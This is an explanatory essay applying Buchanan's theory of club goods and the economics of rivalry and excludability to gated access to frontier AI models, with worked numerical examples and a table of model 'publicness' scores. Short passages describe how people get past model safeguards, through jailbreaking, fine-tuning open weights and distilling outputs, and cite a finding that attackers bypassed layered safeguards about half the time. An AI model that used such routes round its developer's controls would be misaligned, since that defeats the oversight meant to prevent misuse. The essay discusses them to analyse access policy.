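# Buchanan's theory of clubs and gated access to frontier AI models: can exclusion hold back misuse?

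## What is a club good, and what does it mean to gate an AI model?

A club good is something that a group can share and keep outsiders from using, such as a fenced swimming pool. The American economist James Buchanan set out the theory of club goods in 1965 to explain how a group shares them and how many members it should admit. Since about 2020, several companies that build highly capable AI systems have offered them on terms that look rather similar. They keep the systems on their own computers and decide who may use them, at what price and for what purpose, partly to earn money and partly to prevent misuse. Buchanan's theory deals with crowding and how members split the cost, but not with the harm a member might do to outsiders, and few authors have examined at length how well it applies to AI.

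In spring 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave access to about 50 partners, organisations whose software much of the internet depends on. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had used it to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source software, and among the flaws it found there was one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The model built a working attack that a criminal could have used to forge the certificate a browser relies on to confirm that a bank's website is genuine. The flaw now has a patch, but someone else with the same model could have exploited it to set up a fake bank website.

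Anthropic wanted to give defenders access without giving it to attackers, and it wrote at the time that no company, itself included, had safeguards good enough to give everyone access. Whether a developer can selectively exclude attackers depends a lot on what kind of good a model is. Economists classify goods by two properties.

### Rivalry and excludability

Rivalry is the degree to which one person's use of a good leaves less of it for others. If you eat a sandwich, nobody else can eat it, whereas any number of people can enjoy the same symphony. Excludability is the degree to which a supplier can keep people from using the good. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a street light cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. The entry on *Public Goods* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paul Samuelson with the modern statement of rivalry in 1954 and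 Richard Musgrave with adding excludability in 1959. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good.

| | Easy to keep people out | Hard to keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
| **Many people can use it at once** | Club good: a film in a cinema | Pure public good: street lighting |

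In Buchanan's theory, a club good is a shareable good that can be restricted to members and that becomes crowded as more of them join. Economists call the loss that each added user causes to existing users congestion. Textbooks often use "club good" more broadly, for any shareable good that people can be excluded from. A swimming pool is prone to congestion. An online film that a million people can stream without slowing one another down has almost none, so it is a club good in the textbook sense but not really in Buchanan's.

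Goods do not fit the table's categories so neatly in practice. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* points out in explaining Buchanan that a road behaves like a public good when it is empty but not when it is jammed. Even in a half-empty cinema, one person can sit in front of another and block part of their view. Excludability can also change, sometimes within a few decades. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital technology has since allowed broadcasters to shut out people who do not pay.

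Whether people can be excluded from a good depends as much on cost as on technical possibility. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, an article on why economies grow, gives the example of a parking space at a shopping centre, which holds only one car. The owner could post a guard at every space, but the guard would cost more than the space is worth, so in practice anyone can park there. Exclusion cost is the general name for what it takes to keep non-members out, including the checks, the monitoring and the loss of legitimate users whom the checks wrongly turn away. Romer treats rivalry as a matter of technology alone, but excludability as a matter of both technology and the legal system, since a firm can protect a computer program with either encryption or a legal ban on copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same point about fences. People can get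 over any fence, but it makes trespassing more of a bother and shows that the owner objects, and the courts can then enforce the owner's right to keep people out.

Most exclusion, then, is partial. Partial excludability means that a supplier can make unauthorised use harder without ending it. A newspaper's paywall stops the casual reader, but a subscriber can give an outsider access by lending a friend the password, or share the contents by emailing an article's text to twenty people. The newspaper can tolerate a fair amount of both, because it needs only enough readers to pay.

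Romer's theory of growth rests on goods of this kind. A design for a new product costs a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy, and any number of factories can use it at once. Firms still pay for research as long as they can keep part of the benefit to themselves, so a gate that keeps out 95 per cent of non-payers is a commercial success. This reasoning concerns revenue and does not carry over to misuse unchanged. With a model that finds software flaws, the worry is external harm, the damage that a user does to people outside the club, and a single user may do a lot of it. Keeping out 95 per cent of would-be attackers might therefore be a success or a disaster, depending on what the other 5 per cent can do. Romer does not discuss this, but it follows fairly directly from the definitions.

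### What the gate is made of

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets them by training, in which a computer adjusts them over and over to improve the model's output. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights, a lot at the time. Training is expensive but copying the finished file is cheap, so the weights fit Romer's description of a design quite well. Running the model, however, takes computing hardware every time. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word or part of a longer one, and developers commonly charge by the token.

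Most outsiders reach a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) through a chat website or an API. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's reply. The model's weights stay on those servers. Here, gated access means offering a model as a hosted service to approved users while keeping the weights private.

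Approval can require only an email address and a credit card. For stricter approval, developers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term borrowed from banking, in which a firm verifies who a customer is and sometimes asks what the customer intends to do. OpenAI planned to use identity verification and KYC checks to decide who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, as Security Boulevard reported in *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* (2026).

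Once users have access to a model, safeguards still apply. These are the training, filters and monitoring that make the model refuse harmful requests or that block its answers. By late 2025 developers were layering several safeguards so that if one failed, others would still be in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy and reports that in tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

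An access tier is a level of approval that determines which models a user may reach and which safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows GPT-5.5's replies to the same request at two tiers. The request was for a working attack on an already published flaw, which a defender might use to check that a repair has held. On the default tier, the user got a warning or a refusal with an offer of safer help, while a vetted defender got the code. The host of a model can therefore give a person access to some of its abilities but not others, which a cinema cannot easily do because everyone who gets in sees the same film.

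### Hosting a model and releasing its weights

The alternative to hosting is to publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented hardware.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that people can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, while hosting the model lets them use the tool without getting the file. The host can require users to log in, limit how many requests each may send, forbid some purposes, watch for violations and close the accounts of people who break the rules. It can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be more dangerous than it looked at launch.

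OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, detected and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) argued that this would have been impossible with open weights, because the groups could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI. The argument seems right, even though OpenAI sells hosted access and so has an interest in making it. But closing an account ends only one customer's use of one service, and OpenAI does not report in the comment what the hackers did next.

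A developer that releases a model's weights has none of these powers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI, identifies two main difficulties: nobody can recall a model after release, and users can get round its built-in safeguards. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, or jailbreak it, which means wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. Jailbreaking works on hosted models too, but the host may notice the attempt and can fix the weakness for all users at once, which nobody can do for copies on other people's computers.

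Shevlane thinks a developer cannot publish only the harmless part of a model, and gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its builders worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get any text out of it. The model was useless without that code, but a user who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, offensive remarks included. Withholding the code therefore could not allow good uses while preventing bad ones. Shevlane also considers a compromise in which the user holds a local copy that needs a licence key or has encrypted weights. This gives the developer some control over who runs the model but no direct view of what they do with it, and Shevlane calls the whole approach an uphill struggle.

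Open weights also have benefits, which OpenAI acknowledged in the same comment. They let academics study a model's internals, and let people adapt a model or run it on their own devices. For a model with little capacity for harm, these benefits may well outweigh the loss of control.

Hosting does not make exclusion complete either, because a hosted model can leak in two ways similar to those of the newspaper's paywall. First, outsiders can get hold of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI began by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Second, outsiders can use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one so that it acquires some of the old one's abilities. This requires many answers, each of which may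 look innocent, but no access to the weights. Shevlane (2022) called this model stealing and suggested limiting the number of requests as one defence. In economic terms, a hosted model is partially excludable, and an open-weight model is almost non-excludable.

### How gated access began, 2019 to 2022

The practice of gating AI models grew out of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two sizes in May and August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that OpenAI's monitoring had found some discussion of misuse but very little actual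 misuse, and warned that state-backed groups would be hard to detect. Students at two universities had meanwhile replicated the model, which limited what further secrecy could achieve. With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and offered an API instead. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the API would bring in revenue, few others could afford to run so large a model, and the company could respond to misuse after launch. Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the model before it went live and cut off uses such as spam and harassment. Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement structured access and counted GPT-3 as an early example. Under Shevlane's definition, a developer must prevent harmful use of the model and prevent users from modifying or reproducing it to escape the restrictions. GPT-2 did not qualify, because OpenAI could not control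 any version after releasing it.

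## What did Buchanan's theory of clubs show?

When OpenAI invited applications for GPT-3, it had to decide how many people to let in. Buchanan's theory concerns roughly this kind of decision, though its standard example is a swimming pool. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), Buchanan treated the number of people who share a good as something to work out, like its price or quantity. The best number is one for a sandwich and everybody in the street for street lighting. Economists at the time had a mature theory of goods used by one person, a new theory of goods shared by everybody, and very little on anything in between. Yet people shared things in groups of all sizes, and how much they shared seemed to depend on economic circumstances. Buchanan noted that European hotels had more communal bathrooms than American ones, and that the rich owned private pools while people on low and middle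 incomes organised shared ones.

### Samuelson and the question of who pays

Paul Samuelson introduced the new theory in a 1954 article, which Hammond describes in *The Economist as Social Physician*. The article ran to two and a half pages and gave no example of a real good. Samuelson worked out how much a society should produce of a good with no rivalry at all. It should keep producing the good until the total amount people would pay for a little more of it falls to the cost of that little more. Suppose a street light costs 100 dollars and is worth one dollar to each of 150 residents. None of them would buy it alone, but together they value it at 150 dollars, so the street should have it.

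The rule determines how many lights to build but not who pays for them. Samuelson dealt with this by adding a social welfare function, a formula that uses some ethical standard to rank every possible outcome for a society, including how well off each person ends up. Once somebody has chosen the standard, there is a single best outcome, and each resident's contribution follows from it. Samuelson did not think choosing the standard was part of an economist's scientific work. He also doubted that anyone could find out how much each resident values the lights. A resident who expects a light to go up anyway has an incentive to say it is worth nothing to them, so neither a market nor a vote reliably finds the right number of lights.

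Buchanan disliked the social welfare function from the start. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces the objection through letters to Samuelson and an unpublished comment, all from 1955. Buchanan thought the function would express the values of whoever wrote it, and that taxes based on it would coerce people who did not share those values. It also required an outside observer to know what people would pay before they had faced the choice, and Buchanan thought there was nothing to know until then. For example, if factory smoke dirties someone's washing, any figure for what they would pay for cleaner air is close to a guess until they have a real opportunity to pay for it.

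The alternative came from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wanted taxes to work like prices and everyone to consent to them. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, could improve their shared garden for 100 dollars. The improvement is worth 70 dollars to Ann and 40 to Ben, so it is worth making. If they split the cost equally, Ben refuses, because he would pay 50 dollars for something worth 40 to him. If Ann pays 65 and Ben pays 35, each comes out five dollars ahead and both agree. Their agreement shows that neither loses, so nobody has to weigh Ann's welfare against Ben's. This is why Buchanan wanted individual prices for shared goods. He conceded to Samuelson that this requirement was redundant for anyone who accepted a social welfare function, since the function already determined what each person paid.

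But Ben might understate what the improvement is worth to him. If he says 31 dollars, Ann may end up paying 69. If he says 20, the deal falls through, because Ann will not pay 80 for something worth 70 to her. Samuelson repeatedly raised this objection. In 1967, when Buchanan used a model in which a seller charges each customer exactly what the good is worth to them, Samuelson replied that such a seller was just another name for God. Buchanan partly agreed. In *How “Should” Common-Access Facilities Be Financed?* (1971), he treated unanimous agreement more as a benchmark than as a practical method, because it takes time and rewards people for holding out.

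Marciano describes two reasons why Buchanan was nevertheless more hopeful than Samuelson. The first was group size. In a large group, each person takes everyone else's behaviour as given and contributes nothing, while people in a small group respond to each other and are more likely to cooperate. The second was exclusion. If the neighbours can lock the garden, Ben loses the use of it by claiming that it is worth nothing to him. A member who pays a fee for access shows that he values the good at least as much as the fee, but not how much more. Ben can therefore still understate the garden's value to him, so exclusion solves only part of Samuelson's problem.

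In Buchanan's theory, exclusion therefore serves to stop people from enjoying the good without paying. He called a theory of clubs "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". He thought sufficiently flexible property law would make exclusion possible in almost every case, even for lighthouses and vaccines. *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, a chapter from his 1968 book on public goods, gives the example of hunting land, which is close to a private good if landowners can prosecute poachers but is otherwise open to anyone who wants to hunt there.

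### The model

In its usual textbook form, the model starts from how well off a member is, which economists call utility. It depends on three things:

U(y, X, s)

Here y is the money the member has left for private spending, X is the size of the shared facility and s is the number of members. More money and a larger facility both make the member better off. More members can make the member better or worse off. In a nearly empty dance hall, the first few arrivals may improve the evening for everybody, but past some point each new arrival makes it worse.

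Members split the cost of the facility, C(X), equally, so someone with income I has y = I − C(X)/s left to spend on other things. The club chooses the facility and the membership that make a typical member as well off as possible, which gives two conditions.

The provision condition says how large the facility should be:

U_X / U_y = C′(X) / s

The left side is the money a member would give up for a slightly larger facility, and the right side is that member's share of the extra cost. Multiplying both sides by s gives Samuelson's rule, with the members in place of the whole society. The club should keep building until the total its members would pay for a little more equals the extra cost.

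The membership condition says how many people to admit:

−U_s / U_y = C(X) / s²

The left side is the harm, measured in money, that one more member does to each existing member through crowding. The right side is what each existing member saves because the newcomer shares the cost. If a pool costs 5,000 dollars a year and has 100 members, each pays 50 dollars. With 101 members, each pays about 49.50 dollars, saving roughly 50 cents. The club should admit the newcomer if the extra crowding does less than about 50 cents of harm to each member.

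Both X and s appear in both conditions, so the club must choose them together. The best size for a pool depends on how many people will share the cost, and the best number of members depends on how much room the pool has. In Buchanan's diagram, one curve shows the best membership for each facility size, another shows the best facility size for each membership, and the club does best where the two cross.

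### An example with numbers

Suppose that belonging to a swimming club is worth 300 dollars a year to each member, before crowding and fees. Each person who joins reduces that by 50 cents for everyone. The pool costs F dollars a year, however many people swim in it. The numbers are invented, but they give a formula that is easy to work with:

net benefit per member = 300 − 0.5s − F/s

Adding members raises the crowding term, 0.5s, and lowers each member's fee, F/s. At the best size, one more member would raise the crowding term by as much as it would lower the fee, so 0.5 = F/s², which gives s = √(2F).

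| Members | Net benefit each, pool costs 5,000 | Net benefit each, pool costs 20,000 | Net benefit each, pool costs 20,000 and never gets crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 175 | −125 | −100 |
| 100 | **200** | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 175 | **100** | 200 |
| 400 | 87.50 | 50 | 250 |

With a pool that costs 5,000 dollars a year, the best club has 100 members. Each loses 50 dollars to crowding, pays a fee of 50 dollars and comes out 200 dollars ahead. If an identical pool costs 20,000 dollars, the fee for 100 members would be 200 dollars each, and the club does better to double its membership to 200. The members accept twice the crowding because they need more people to share the bill. Higher fixed costs therefore raise the best size of a club, though in this example a fourfold rise in cost only doubles it. Above 45,000 dollars a year, no size of club is worth joining.

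The last column leaves out crowding. The fee keeps falling as people join and nothing offsets it, so the club has no best size or upper limit. With a million members, the fee would be two cents. Members of such a club have a reason to exclude only people who will not pay.

The example so far keeps the pool the same size. Suppose the club can also build a pool four times as large for 20,000 dollars, in which each member causes a quarter as much crowding. The best membership for the large pool is 400, and each member again nets 200 dollars. If the club builds the large pool but admits only 100 people, each nets 87.50 dollars because the fee is 200 dollars. If it builds the small pool and admits 400, each also nets 87.50 dollars because the pool is so crowded.

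The small pool with 100 members and the large one with 400 are equally good. Kervyn (1970), in *Clubland Revisited*, showed that this happens whenever members care only about how crowded the facility is and doubling its size doubles its cost. There is then a best level of crowding but no best size of club. If larger facilities are cheaper for their size, or simply nicer, the club should keep growing. In the example, if the large pool costs 15,000 dollars instead of 20,000, the best membership is about 346 and each member nets about 213 dollars, more than the small pool can provide. A still larger pool with the same kind of saving would be better still.

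So crowding alone does not give a club a natural size limit. Something must also get worse with absolute size. For example, each extra unit of capacity might cost more, or members might enjoy a large club less even when everyone has room. Kervyn thought that people often do enjoy large social clubs less, since they have less say in running them, but that this is not true of most public services. People do not care how many others share their water supply as long as the taps work. Kervyn concluded that for a wide range of goods that get crowded, the largest possible membership is best if the supplier can expand the facility at will. I think this seriously limits Buchanan's result for any shared good whose supplier can buy more capacity.

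### What the model takes for granted

Buchanan kept the model simple by making four assumptions:

- Members are identical. They have the same tastes and incomes, and all use the facility equally.
- Keeping non-members out costs nothing.
- Everyone pays the same fee.
- What happens inside the club has no effect on anyone outside it.

The assumption of equal fees matters least to the theory. According to Marciano, Buchanan adopted it for simplicity and said that the analysis did not need it. The 1971 essay even argues that poorer users should sometimes pay more. In its example, a town is deciding whether to enlarge a free beach. A richer resident goes six times a year, while a poorer one, who has fewer other ways to spend the time, goes 12 times. The poorer resident may benefit more from a larger beach and may therefore agree to pay more than half the cost. If the town insists on charging richer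 people more, they may vote against the extension, and the poorer resident would lose most.

The model also assumes that people who are turned away can start their own club. Suppose 300 people want to swim and a pool costs 5,000 dollars. Three clubs of 100 would give each person a benefit of 200 dollars, or 60,000 in total. If the town has room for only one pool, the first 100 members would still prefer to stop at 100, so the total would be 20,000 and the other 200 people would get nothing. Admitting all 300 would cut each member's benefit to about 133 dollars but raise the total to 40,000, so the size the members prefer is too small for the town as a whole. The textbook chapter *Club goods and local public goods* discusses a milder version of this problem, in which the population does not divide evenly into clubs of the best size and some people are left over.

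The assumption that matters most for misuse is that clubs have no spillovers onto non-members. In *On Membership in Clubs*, Fraser and Hollander (1990) make this assumption, like the rest of the literature, and say that later work will relax it. The assumption is reasonable for swimming pools, but neither of Buchanan's conditions includes what members do with the good outside the club. The theory as it stands therefore gives a club no reason to refuse someone who pays on time and causes little crowding but harms non-members.

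### Unlike members, charges per visit and costly exclusion

Later economists relaxed the other assumptions one at a time. Martin McGuire's 1974 version treats crowding as a money cost, as if the club spent whatever it took to keep the pool equally pleasant. The club should then grow until the cost of accommodating one more member equals the average cost per member. In the example, the total cost for s members is 5,000 + 0.5s² dollars. With 100 members, that comes to 10,000 dollars, or 100 each, and one more member would add about 100. Newcomers lower everyone's bill until the club reaches that size, because each adds less than the average cost, and raise it after that.

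McGuire also concluded that people with different tastes belong in different clubs. That follows from assuming that every member uses the whole facility to the same extent. But someone who swims daily and someone who swims once a month can happily share a pool if the club can charge them different amounts.

Eitan Berglas made this possible in 1976 by letting members choose how often to visit. Under a flat annual fee, a member keeps visiting until another visit is worth nothing to them, ignoring the crowding they cause. Suppose each visit costs the club a dollar in cleaning and imposes five cents' worth of crowding on each of the other 99 members. The total cost is then 5.95 dollars. A member who values the visit at two dollars will go if it is free but stay home if the club charges 5.95. The charge per visit should therefore equal the total cost of the wear and crowding it causes. Everyone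 pays the same per visit, so heavy users pay more in total.

In the early 1950s Buchanan had proposed something similar for roads, a petrol tax and a licence fee that would together make motorists pay for the congestion they caused. By 1964, Marciano recounts, he had decided that nobody could measure the congestion costs each driver imposed. His theory of clubs instead treats crowding as a reduction in the value of membership. Berglas's charge still depends on how accurately the club can estimate the harm a visit does.

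With charges per visit, economists could model mixed clubs, whose members differ. In the version that Todd Sandler and John Tschirhart surveyed in 1980, a planner ranks households by how much they would gain from joining and admits those above a cutoff. Fraser and Hollander object that clubs are supposed to be voluntary, but here the planner chooses the members. In the model, a household at the cutoff can be better off on the other side of it, in which case it is either in the club against its will or kept out by an unspecified rationing rule.

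In Fraser and Hollander's own model, people decide for themselves whether to join at the given price. Under certain conditions, everyone above some level of income joins and everyone below it stays out. A higher charge per visit can even increase membership. If existing members respond by visiting much less often, the club becomes less crowded, which may attract more people than the higher price puts off. Price in this model sorts people by income and by how much they want the good.

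Some differences between members are harder to price. Kervyn describes a keen golfer who wants an empty course and a member who joined on a doctor's advice and mostly wants company at the bar. No single size of club suits both, and to set different dues the club would have to know what each is willing to pay, which brings back Samuelson's problem. A big city can have a club for each of them. But sorting people into separate clubs can be efficient and still unfair. In Kervyn's example, the rich in a town set up an excellent school and the poor set up a cheap one. Both groups get the best school for what they are willing to spend, but few people would accept that as a defence of the arrangement.

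The remaining assumption is that exclusion is free. Helsley and Strange (1991), in *Exclusion and the Theory of Clubs*, compare two ways of keeping people out. With coarse exclusion, the provider can charge only a membership fee. With fine exclusion, it can also charge per use, which discourages overuse but generally requires more monitoring. Suppose that overuse under a flat fee costs 100 members a total of 2,000 dollars a year. A turnstile that prevents this overuse is worth installing only if it costs less than that. Helsley and Strange show that competing providers choose whichever system is efficient, given what exclusion costs.

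The result matters here because AI developers are firms, not members' cooperatives. It suggests that competition can lead a firm to choose a form of exclusion that is sensible for its customers without being told to. In Helsley and Strange's terms, a flat-price monthly chatbot subscription is coarse exclusion, and an API that bills by the token is fine exclusion. Billing by the token makes heavy users pay for the computing they use, but it charges the same price to someone repairing a bank's software and someone breaking into it.

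## Is a frontier model a club good?

A customer who pays for access to a model by the token gets several things with quite different economic properties. Suppose the customer asks a hosted model to look for flaws in a file-sharing program. The request takes a few minutes of computing time on the developer's chips and draws on a skill the model acquired in training. The customer receives an answer, perhaps a description of a flaw and code that exploits it. After a thousand such answers, the customer may also have learned how to find flaws of that kind, or have taught another model to do it.

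| Part of access | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the developer keep people out? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Yes, when the hardware is busy | Easily, by refusing the request |
| The capability in the weights | No | Yes, while the weights stay private |
| A single output | No | Hardly, once a customer has it |
| What many outputs teach | No | Hardly, and the lesson outlasts the account |

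This breakdown is an inference from the definitions of rivalry and excludability, not an established classification, though economists have written about each part.

### Computing time and capability

Computing time is rival because a chip can do only a limited amount of work at once. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), an article on the economics of automation, treats running a model as rival only when another user takes up capacity or energy. Every answer uses some energy, so running a model is nearly always slightly rival, and it becomes strongly rival when the servers are full.

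*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shared AI service as a classic case of congestion, because every job the provider admits slows down the others. If 1,000 jobs are running and one more delays each of them by a hundredth of a second, the combined delay is ten seconds. Providers manage congestion through prices, giving discounts for work that can wait and selling reserved capacity for urgent work. This pricing is roughly the charge for crowding that Berglas proposed for clubs.

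*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) models users who adapt a language model either by fine-tuning it or by putting examples in their prompts. Their choices affect server load, and congestion can rise or fall as the model's original training improves.

The capability is different. Romer compares a design with a person's ability to add. The ability to add is rival because a person can be in only one place and can't solve many problems at once, and because training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design isn't tied to a particular body, so it can be used in many places at once, and making a second copy costs less than creating the first.

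A model can turn a rival skill into a nonrival one. An expert in software flaws can examine only one program at a time, but once a model has learned to do the same work, its developer can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Romer was not writing about AI, but his distinction matters for misuse because a shortage of experts limits how many attacks people can mount. A model with the same skill replaces that limit with a limit on computing.

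The capability has no lock of its own, so the developer can exclude people from it only while the weights stay private.

### What happens after the answer arrives

When the developer gives a customer an answer, it hands over information, which is hard to sell. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that any buyer can reproduce information at little cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Patents and similar rights only partly prevent this, because one piece of information is hard to distinguish sharply from a similar one, and using it productively reveals at least some of it. Employees also take what they know from one firm to another.

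Arrow also noticed a paradox for buyers, who cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then have no need to pay. Hosting a model largely avoids this, because a customer can try it on a few problems and judge its value without receiving the weights. But the customer keeps the information in the trial answers, and an attacker may need only one answer.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what hosted models cost, argues that tokens differ from e-books and software licences because a buyer can neither store nor resell them. That is true of the computing, which the customer uses up as the model runs, but the output is as easy to copy as an e-book. If a customer posts exploit code written by the model on a forum, the developer can close the customer's account, but the forum's readers will still have the code.

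Controlling what people learn from information is harder still. Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out to resist high heat. An inventor who hears of this and tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and Arrow thought patent law would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to make every such inventor pay.

Romer built the same idea into his model of growth. The inventor of a widget can use a patent to stop other firms from making widgets, but another inventor can read the patent and learn something that helps in designing a different product. Romer calls designs partially excludable because, in his model, an owner has complete control over the use of a design in production but none over what researchers learn from it.

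A developer is in a similar but worse position. Romer's model assumes that new products are never close substitutes for old ones, so the wodget does not take customers from the widget. But distillation may produce a model that does much the same work as the original, on hardware the developer does not control. A developer that loses control of enough outputs can therefore also lose some control over the capability.

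### The strict test

The economist Todd Sandler defines a club good narrowly. It must be at least partly rival, and exclusion must be cheap enough for the club to charge users for the crowding they cause. Pay-per-view television fails this test because one more household watching a film takes nothing from the others. The film company excludes people only to collect revenue, not to protect other viewers from crowding as a swimming club protects its members. If a film costs five dollars to watch and a household would have paid three, excluding that household loses three dollars' worth of enjoyment without saving anyone anything.

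Buchanan described the same problem for goods with no rivalry at all. According to his chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, excluding anyone from such a good once it exists is inefficient, because serving additional consumers costs nothing.

Other writers follow the broader textbook usage. McNutt (1998) writes in *Public Goods & Club Goods*, "A public good that becomes excludable is a club good". *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists streaming services as club goods alongside cinemas and toll roads. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds several characteristics of a club good in AI services, since many people can use a model at once until computing capacity runs short, and suppliers can exclude people through subscriptions, licences and APIs.

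The looser usage is good enough for deciding whether a firm can charge for something, but it does not help with Buchanan's question of how many people to admit. McNutt acknowledges that if serving an extra consumer costs nothing, the price should be zero and there is no need to exclude anyone, yet somebody still has to cover the cost of providing the good.

Under the strict test, only part of gated access to AI is a club good. The servers qualify because customers share them, they get crowded, and the developer can charge for the crowding. But the theory sets no firm limit on membership even for the servers, since a developer can buy more chips, and Kervyn showed that a club that can expand at constant cost has no best size. The capability in the model's weights and the model's outputs both fail the test. For example, a million people can draw on the model's knowledge of software flaws without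 using any of it up.

Club theory can explain why a developer limits usage and charges per token, since both are ways to manage crowding. It can't explain identity checks or bans on particular purposes, which have little to do with crowding.

The checks can still be justified, because Sandler's objection to exclusion holds only if an extra user makes nobody worse off. An extra viewer of a film meets that condition, but an extra user of a model that writes exploits may not. Most such users harm nobody, but a few could cost other people millions. The case for gating a dangerous capability therefore rests on external harm, which the strict test leaves out, and applies only to people who are reasonably likely to cause it. Turning away a harmless user causes the same kind of loss as excluding a viewer from pay-per-view.

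### The argument over subscription television

Economists had a version of this argument around 1960, when the US Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to allow subscription television. A station would scramble its signal, and viewers would pay to unscramble it. Samuelson argued in 1958 that a descrambler does not turn a public good into a private good that the market can handle. In his view, goods should sell at marginal cost, the cost of serving one more person. Letting one more family tune in costs nothing, so he saw no reason to exclude any family that would enjoy the programme.

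In *The Case of a Pure Public Good*, written at the RAND Corporation, Minasian (1963) objected that this rule takes the programme as given. Under the rule, a station that broadcast nothing but a constant beep would count as optimal as long as anyone could tune in free. Taken literally, there would also be no case for a second channel, because it would use scarce resources when everyone could watch the first at no extra cost.

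Minasian thought it more important to ask how the system of payment affects which programmes exist. Advertisers paid for "free" television, and they wanted large audiences of people likely to buy their products. Minasian reported that network programmes did not become profitable until they passed about 30 million viewers, so programmes with 15 to 25 million were going off the air. If those viewers had been able to pay ten cents each, they would have put up 1.5 to 2.5 million dollars to keep a programme. A small audience willing to pay a lot had no way to show it. Public funding would not solve the problem, since voters would then choose the programmes and majorities would tend to get their way.

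Minasian made the same case in a journal article in 1964, and Samuelson replied in the same issue that Minasian had "scandalously misinterpreted" his remarks. Hammond, who reconstructs the exchange, agrees that Minasian misread Samuelson, who had called television a mixed good, not a pure public one, and had not said whether subscription or advertising was better. Hammond also thinks the misreading was understandable, since Samuelson's analysis seemed to lead toward a recommendation that he never made. Both men agreed that the theory of public goods helps little in choosing between a market and collective provision.

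Buchanan tried to mediate in 1967. He thought both sides had mixed up pure theory, invented examples and a live policy question, so he proposed a deliberately artificial case. An island receives a distant signal through a single antenna. The islanders could get the signal free and pay for the antenna through taxes matched to what each gains, or a monopolist could charge each islander exactly what the signal is worth to them. Buchanan showed that both arrangements could be efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Under both, everyone who wants the signal gets it. Samuelson's objection to the all-knowing seller does not refute this reasoning, but it does make it hard to apply.

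A hosted model raises the same dispute with larger sums. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the cost of training a model at between $1 million and $400 million. A developer that charged only for the computing behind each answer would never get that money back. Romer's general argument about designs is that a firm can double its output by doubling its factories and workers without paying for a second design, so if it sells at marginal cost, nothing is left to pay for the design it has. Someone has to pay more than marginal cost, or a government has to fund the work.

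Arrow argues that information that already exists should be free to everyone, apart from the cost of sending it, but that free information gives nobody a reason to produce more. Firms support invention by restricting the use of what they invent, and the more they succeed, the more it is underused. So Samuelson was mainly right about access to a model that already exists, and Minasian was mainly right about the incentive to build the next one.

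If the way people pay determines what gets made, as Minasian argued, then a developer that earns its money from software firms has good reason to train models that are excellent at software. Such models will tend to be good at finding software flaws as well. Charging for access may therefore help create some of the capabilities that developers then have to gate.

### An attempt to measure how public a model is

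Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, treat the question as one of degree. They give language models a score between 0 and 1 on a Public Goods Index, which is the plain average of three other scores:

PGI = (non-rivalry + non-excludability + net externalities) / 3

They measure non-rivalry by combining a service's capacity, judged mainly by how many requests it allows per minute, with its number of users. They base non-excludability on the licence and the price. They calculate net externalities by weighing a model's benefits to others, measured by downloads and academic citations, against its misuse risk, bias and environmental harm. They applied the index to two open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and three hosted models.

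| Model | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net externalities | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

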